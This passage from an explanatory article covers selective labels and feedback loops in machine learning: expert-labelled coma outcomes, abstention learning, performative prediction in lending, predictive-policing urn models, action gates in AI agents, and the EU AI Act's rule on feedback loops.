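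All the experts put the chance below 1% for 36% of patients, and all put it at 1% or more for 16%. For the other 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. Medical stakeholders had identified that threshold as clinically relevant in earlier research. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere, which may reflect local habits as well as local knowledge. All the experts knew that the patients had died, which could have made them more pessimistic.

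*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses these estimates to train and test models. It covers 1,068 patients with known outcomes, of whom 726 recovered, and 1,429 whose outcomes are unknowable. The researchers averaged the experts' estimates for each patient in the second group, then trained a neural network to predict the known outcomes while penalising it for deviating from those averages. They scored the two groups separately because matching an expert's estimate is not the same as being accurate.

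| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknowable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees, expert averages as labels | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Network, moderate alignment with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Network, strong alignment with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

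The AUROCs are almost identical, so a hospital that compared only AUROCs would see no difference between the models. The network trained on known outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. In its training group, 68% of patients recovered, while most of the other patients were in deeper comas. This optimism is expected when skilled people select the cases.

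Moving closer to the experts made the probabilities for patients with known outcomes less accurate. Giving all of these patients a 68% chance of a good outcome would produce a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either aligned network achieved. Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the training method, because the strongly aligned network counted each known poor outcome 32 times. That weighting alone would turn a true 68% chance into 6%. The decision trees had no such weighting and still lost some accuracy, so the conflict between matching the experts and predicting known outcomes isn't entirely an artefact of the weighting.

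The researchers don't claim that the experts' estimates are the true chances of recovery. A hospital that used the strongly aligned model to advise on withdrawing treatment would feed the profession's current pessimism back into its decisions. If that pessimism is mistaken for some patients, they would continue to die before anyone could discover the mistake.

### When abstaining hides the label

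Abstention can also remove labels that a system would otherwise have had. Suppose a bank stops automatically accepting 1,000 borderline applicants a year and sends them to reviewers, who accept 400. The bank used to observe outcomes for all 1,000 and now observes only 400. The 600 missing outcomes may not be missing at random, because the reviewers may choose whom to accept for reasons nobody records.

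In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study whether a system can still learn when abstaining hides labels. Their learner receives cases one at a time. Some come from a fixed population, and an adversary inserts others to cause mistakes. For each case, the learner predicts yes or no, or abstains. Abstaining counts as an error on an ordinary case but not on an inserted one. In the censored version of the problem, the learner sees the label only if it makes a prediction.

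Yu and Blanchard prove that learning is still possible when some labels are hidden. For T cases, their algorithm makes at most about T^(3α) wrong predictions and T^(1−α) needless abstentions, where the operator can choose any α from 0 to 1/3. At α = 1/4, both limits grow as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, each limit is 10% of the cases when T is 10,000 and about 3% when T is a million. The guarantee is nearly the same as when every label is visible. The algorithm runs many candidate learners, each with its own guesses at the few labels it needs, and ignores any candidate that has made too many visible mistakes.

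They also prove that no learner can make both wrong predictions and needless abstentions very rare, even with every label visible. For any learner, some stream of a million cases leads to an average of at least 31 wrong predictions or at least 500 needless abstentions.

An operator cannot use this algorithm directly, because the number of candidates is enormous and the theory assumes that labels follow a rule without noise. It also assumes that the operator learns the label after either a yes or a no. That may be true of a diagnostic aid when doctors test the patient anyway, but it is not true of lending.

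### Reviewing a random sample of confident declines

Since confidence-based rules never refer the cases about which a model is most sure, an operator should set aside some review time for a random sample of them:

1. List the cases that the system declined automatically, including those with the most extreme scores.
2. Draw a random sample and log each case's probability of selection. Sample more heavily in regions without recent labels.
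3. Mix in some accepted cases whose outcomes the operator knows but the reviewers do not. Elmer and colleagues did this with 30 patients who had recovered.
4. Hide the model's score and decision. Have two reviewers independently estimate the probability of a good outcome.
5. Look for the real outcome where one exists, for example by contacting the cardholder or ordering the test.
6. Store the reviewers' estimates, any real outcomes and the selection probabilities in separate columns.
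7. Apply inverse-probability weights, and compare the share of good cases with the share the model predicted.
8. Where the two differ, release some of those cases at random if their outcomes depend on acceptance. Choose them without regard to the reviewers' opinions, so that the results test the reviewers as well as the model.

Suppose a payments company samples 300 blocked payments to which its model gave a 99% fraud probability. If the model is well calibrated, about three should be legitimate. If cardholders confirm that 15 are, the share is 5% (95% interval about 3% to 8%), and the model is clearly overconfident. Reviewing the payments costs $1,500 at $5 each, whereas releasing them could cost more than $50,000.

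Analysts' opinions alone would be much weaker evidence. Suppose that, on cases with known outcomes, analysts clear 70% of legitimate payments but also 3% of frauds. If the model were right that only 1% of blocked payments are legitimate, analysts would still clear 3.7% of the blocked payments. If they clear 5%, the corrected estimate of the legitimate share is (5 − 3)/(70 − 3), or 3%. This correction assumes that analysts are as accurate on blocked payments as on the accepted payments used to test them, but blocked payments are probably harder to judge.

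## Retraining over many rounds

Releasing some declined cases at random, or reviewing confident declines, gives an operator better data for its next model. That model's decisions then determine which outcomes the model after it can learn from. Stripe's second fraud model failed for this reason after a single retraining. When an operator retrains every month or quarter, the successive models may never converge, or they may converge on a bad model.

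### Filtering labels and changing behaviour

Most of the feedback loops described so far only filter labels. The bank's model determines whose outcomes the bank sees, but the applicants and their chances of repaying stay the same. A model can also change people's behaviour. Applicants who hear that a lender dislikes open credit lines may close a few before applying, which improves their scores without making them likelier to repay. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if acting on them influences the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Traffic forecasts are another of the paper's examples, because drivers change their routes in response.

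A random sample of applicants collected under one model is still a fair sample under the next if the loop only filters labels, but it may be out of date as soon as the bank deploys a new version if the model changes behaviour. To test for an effect on repayment, a bank can run two models at once, randomly assign applicants to them, and accept a random share of each group. It then compares the two groups' repayment rates among randomly accepted applicants with the same features. This test misses any effect on what people do before they apply, because both groups have heard the same things about the lender.

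### Repeated risk minimisation

Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest way of retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation. The operator finds the model with the lowest average loss on the latest data, deploys it, collects the resulting data, and repeats the process.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank adds enough interest to raise the default rate by half a point. The first model predicts 10%, the bank raises its rates, and 15% of borrowers default. The second model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next rounds give 18.75% and 19.4%, and the default rate approaches 20%. A model that predicts 20% produces a default rate of 20%, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

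The steps shrink because a one-point change in the prediction moves the default rate by only half a point. If it moved the rate by a full point, defaults would rise by ten points every round until nobody repaid. The general condition for convergence uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move for a given change in the model's parameters.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
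- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round at least halves the distance. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that retraining "overcomes performativity" when it converges in this way.

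If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. A traffic app's forecasts could alternate in the same way if predicting congestion kept every driver off a road and predicting clear traffic brought them all back.

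*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes whether retraining converges from whether it converges near the best model. In the loan example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.16. If the bank predicted no risk for anyone and charged everyone the lowest rate, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one when the data respond weakly to the model, but here the response is too strong for their limit on the distance between the two models to be useful.

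### Why accepted cases are not enough

The convergence result assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcome. With a cut-off, a tiny change in the model can remove a whole group from the data. If 1,000 applicants score 0.801 under one version and 0.799 under the next, a bank that lends only to applicants scoring 0.80 or above no longer observes their outcomes. No small value of ε can describe this jump. The earlier example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a regression without an intercept, shows that training only on accepted cases can break the convergence guarantee even if applicants never react to the model.

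Repeated retraining can produce a cycle. Suppose 74% of one segment of applicants would repay, the bank breaks even at 80%, and it trains only on last year's loans. When those loans include nobody from the segment, the model extrapolates from other borrowers and predicts 85%, so the bank lends to the segment. The next model learns the true rate, and the bank stops lending to them. A year later, those loans have dropped out of the training data, the prediction returns to 85%, and the bank makes the same unprofitable loans again. The bank could end the cycle by keeping its old data.

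Retraining can also settle on the wrong model. The bank that stopped lending to a segment where 70% would repay gets the same estimate every time it retrains, because it receives no new outcomes from that segment. Small differences between successive versions therefore don't show that the model is right about declined cases.

### Retraining for the worst case

The remedy in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* is to stop the model from treating declined cases as if they did not exist. Each round has four steps:

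1. For accepted cases, calculate the ordinary loss from the real outcomes.
2. For each declined case, set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a good outcome, and calculate the loss at whichever limit makes it larger.
3. Choose the parameters that minimise the total, and deploy the model.
4. Use the newly accepted cases to narrow the limits.

The second step only needs to check the two limits, because the expected loss is linear in the probability. In practice, the method replaces the larger of the two losses with a smooth function that is always slightly above it, which preserves the strong convexity that the convergence argument needs. The table gives the prediction that minimises each version of the log loss for one declined applicant, assuming the model is flexible enough to fit that applicant separately.

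| Limits on repayment probability | Exact worst case | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10–70% | 50% | 43% |
| 16–24% | 24% | 20% |

Without information about an applicant, the model predicts 50% rather than a value near 0% or 100%. In the earlier regression without an intercept, smoothing would raise the estimate for declined applicants from 0.7% to about 47%. This reduces overconfidence, but a bank that breaks even at 80% would still decline these applicants and so get no labels for them.

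To narrow the limits, the bank has to assume a maximum rate at which the chance of repayment changes with applicants' features. The factor Γ in a sensitivity analysis instead compares people with the same features. Suppose repayment changes by at most 3 percentage points for each point of credit score, and 70% of borrowers with a score of 60 repay. For a declined applicant with a score of 50, the limits are 40% and 100%. If an earlier, more lenient model accepted people with a score of 52, and 55% of them repaid, the limits narrow to 49% and 61%. When the model itself affects repayment, old loans are weaker evidence, so the method widens the limits more the more the model has changed since those loans were made.

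The proof shows that, under this form of retraining, the model eventually stays within a distance κ/(1 − η) of the stable model that full information would produce, but it does not show that retraining converges. Here η is εβ/γ, and κ is the largest error that missing labels can cause in one round. The errors from successive rounds can add up to twice κ if η is 0.5, and to ten times κ if η is 0.9.

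### The lending experiment

The researchers tested the method on a simulated lender based on FICO data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender received 100,000 applications and accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. Its logistic regression used credit score and whether the applicant was Black or white, with a penalty for differences in average score between the two groups. Credit scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest, by an amount that depended on the model's prediction.

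The lower and upper limits for declined applicants were soon about 10 percentage points apart, and by the end they averaged 16% and 24%. Worst-case retraining had nearly as low a loss as a lender that saw every outcome, and its parameters ended closer to that lender's stable model than those of any other method. Narrow limits were needed to get this close, because the parameters stayed further from the stable model when the limits were fixed at 0 and 100%.

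The simulation's true maximum rate of change was 0.15. The researchers also tried wrong values, including an estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants.

| Assumed maximum rate of change | Distance from stable model | Loss across all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (true value) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 (1.5 times the true value) | 0.282 | 0.336 |
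| 0.287 (estimate from random acceptances) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

Looser limits moved the parameters further from the target but hardly affected the loss. The value that was too low gave the closest match. A bank could not rely on this, because the true probability may then lie outside the limits and the guarantee no longer applies. A bank with a fixed cut-off also cannot work out the right value from its accepted loans. It needs expert judgement or a random release, and small releases give very cautious values. The estimate was 0.457 from 200 random acceptances and 0.207 from 10,000.

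Pooling old data did not by itself help the simulated lender. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from several earlier deployments can reach a stable model under a wider range of conditions. But the lender did almost exactly as badly when it pooled accepted cases from its last three rounds as when it used only the latest ones. Recent models probably refused much the same people, so the older cases filled few gaps. The doubly robust method, which requires overlap, diverged.

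Another rival method, which repeatedly fills in missing outcomes with its own updated predictions, also matched the fully informed lender's loss when credit scores responded more strongly to the model. Its parameters were further from the stable model, so a lender closer to that model does not necessarily predict better. All these results come from a simulation with only two features, and choosing a sensible maximum rate of change would be much harder with hundreds.

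### Patrols and recorded crime

In predictive policing, labels are missing for places the police did not patrol. Police go where the records show crime and record the crime they find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only patrol to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The share of red balls is both the red neighbourhood's estimated share of crime and the chance that the patrol goes there.

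Even if the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end up with any share of red between 0 and 100%. If the chance of finding a crime is 11% in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, the first eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52% of the crime.

The feedback loop can take a very long time to have a large effect. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, the first neighbourhood's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 more recorded crimes, or more than 300 years of daily patrols. The loop is a practical problem when the crime rates differ more or the model quickly discounts old records.

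Ensign and colleagues simulated the policing of drug crime in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from an urn decided which neighbourhood to patrol, and incidents found there added more balls of that colour. The two neighbourhoods, which had the most recorded incidents, started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use implied that a patrol would find 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.82 in the second, so patrols in proportion to incidents would have given the first 56.7%. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, much as old records drop out of a training window. If chance is ignored, these figures give the first neighbourhood 62% of patrols at the start, 76% after a year and 94% after 1,000 days. If no balls disappeared, its share would be about 70% after 1,000 days. Ensign and colleagues' simulations, which included chance,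 ended with every patrol going to the first neighbourhood.

One way to correct the feedback loop in predictive policing is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, with a probability equal to the share of patrols the neighbourhood receives. Suppose two neighbourhoods both have a 10% chance of crime a day, and one gets 900 patrols while the other gets 100. Patrols find 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves nine from each, which matches their equal crime rates. Inverse-probability weighting would give the same ratio and keep all 100 records. Neither method works for a neighbourhood that never gets a patrol.

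Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the software. In year-long simulations, its predictions varied around the true ratio but were still noisy.

Residents also report crimes, wherever the patrols are, and these reports weaken the loop. With equal weight on reports and patrol discoveries, the equations for the Oakland example give the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run, only three points too many. But this assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. If residents of the second neighbourhood reported crime at half the rate of those in the first, the first would get about 76%. Reports also help less with drug use, which often has no victim to call the police.

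The urn model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter crime, heavily patrolled neighbourhoods will appear safer than they would without patrols, and the correction cannot remove that effect.

### Gates in AI agents

An AI agent acts by doing things such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. Many of these actions take a lot of time or computation, so a designer may add a gate, a small model that predicts which actions are worth taking and blocks the rest. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that a gate that learns from the actions it permits censors its own training data. If it scores a useful action too low, the agent never takes that action, so no result can correct the score. The agent also changes as it learns, so old results may not show what it could do with the same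 action now.

Randomising the choice among permitted actions does not help, because actions below the threshold are still never executed. Wang and colleagues propose executing a fixed share of blocked actions regardless of score, then weighting the results by the known probabilities of execution. Suppose a gate permits 2,000 of 10,000 proposed actions, and 1,200 of those are useful. The operator runs 1% of the 8,000 blocked actions, and 8 of these 80 are useful. This implies that about 800 of the blocked actions are useful, so the gate misses roughly 40% of all useful actions. The check adds 4% to the number of executions, but because it samples only 80 blocked actions, the true number of missed useful actions could be from about 400 to 1,500.

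Wang and colleagues describe the hidden results as missing not at random. But if the gate decides only from logged information, the problem is a lack of overlap, as with a bank's fixed cut-off, and executing some declined cases at random fixes it.

This is a theoretical argument, not a measured effect in working agents. Wang and colleagues leave open how many blocked actions a gate must sample while the agent keeps changing, and they consider this the problem in their framework that most needs theory. Sampling is also unsuitable for a gate that blocks dangerous actions, such as deleting files or sending money. An operator could run some of those actions in an isolated copy of the system or ask a person to judge them, though the person's judgement may differ from what would actually happen.

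### A standing routine

An operator that retrains regularly can watch for these problems with a few permanent records and checks:

1. Keep every labelled case, even after it is too old for the main training set. Cases that a more lenient model accepted may be the only evidence about people whom the current model declines.
2. Log the model version, score, acceptance probability and any human override with each decision, along with the features as they were at the time.
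3. Count the new labels from each part of the declined region every quarter.
4. Keep a fixed panel of about 1,000 past declined applicants, and score them with every new model before deployment.
5. Compare the outcomes of random releases with the model's predictions for them.

The panel separates changes in the model from changes in the applicants. If new applicants score lower than last year's but the panel's scores have not changed, the applicants are different. If the panel's average predicted repayment rate falls from 30% to 22% and then to 15% over three versions, the model is scoring the same people lower. If the declined region produced no labels in that time, the model is becoming more confident without new evidence.

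The operator should decide in advance what will trigger new exploration or delay a release. The thresholds below are starting points for a lender.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from part of the declined region | Fewer than 100 in a year | Release more cases there at random |
| Panel's average predicted repayment rate | Moves by 5 points with few new labels | Delay the new model and compare it with models of other kinds |
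| Outcomes of random releases | Prediction outside their 95% interval | Recalibrate and release more similar cases |
| New applicants' scores | Average moves by 5 points but the panel's does not | Check for changes in who applies or how they fill in the form |
| Cut-off, credit policy or product | Any change that declines a new group | Start random releases in that group immediately |

Meeting the first threshold can be expensive. The bank in the audit example received 1,500 applications with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 and accepted three. It would need to make 97 more loans, a release rate of about 6.5%. On the earlier loan terms, if 65% of these borrowers repaid, the bank would lose about $1,500 per loan, or $146,000 a year. For a riskier group, it might settle for 25 labels, which give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, enough to tell whether a group with a predicted repayment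 rate of 5% actually repays half the time.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rule on feedback loops for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or minimize the risk that a system's possibly biased outputs will influence the data it later takes in. They must also take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops.

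As originally adopted, the Act would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so an operator should confirm which date now applies to its system.

The rule does not mention selective labels, but it appears to cover a model that retrains on the outcomes of its own acceptances. The EU AI Regulation Decoded newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for* gives the example of a screening tool that sees outcomes only for the candidates it advanced, and calls the rule Article 15's "most under-documented obligation". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a bank that trains a separate new version every quarter, since the deployed model itself never learns. It also does not specify which mitigation measures are enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence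 Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions more generally. Until regulators or courts settle these questions, a lender's best evidence of compliance is probably a dated log of its acceptance probabilities, its label counts in the declined region, and what it did when a trigger went off.
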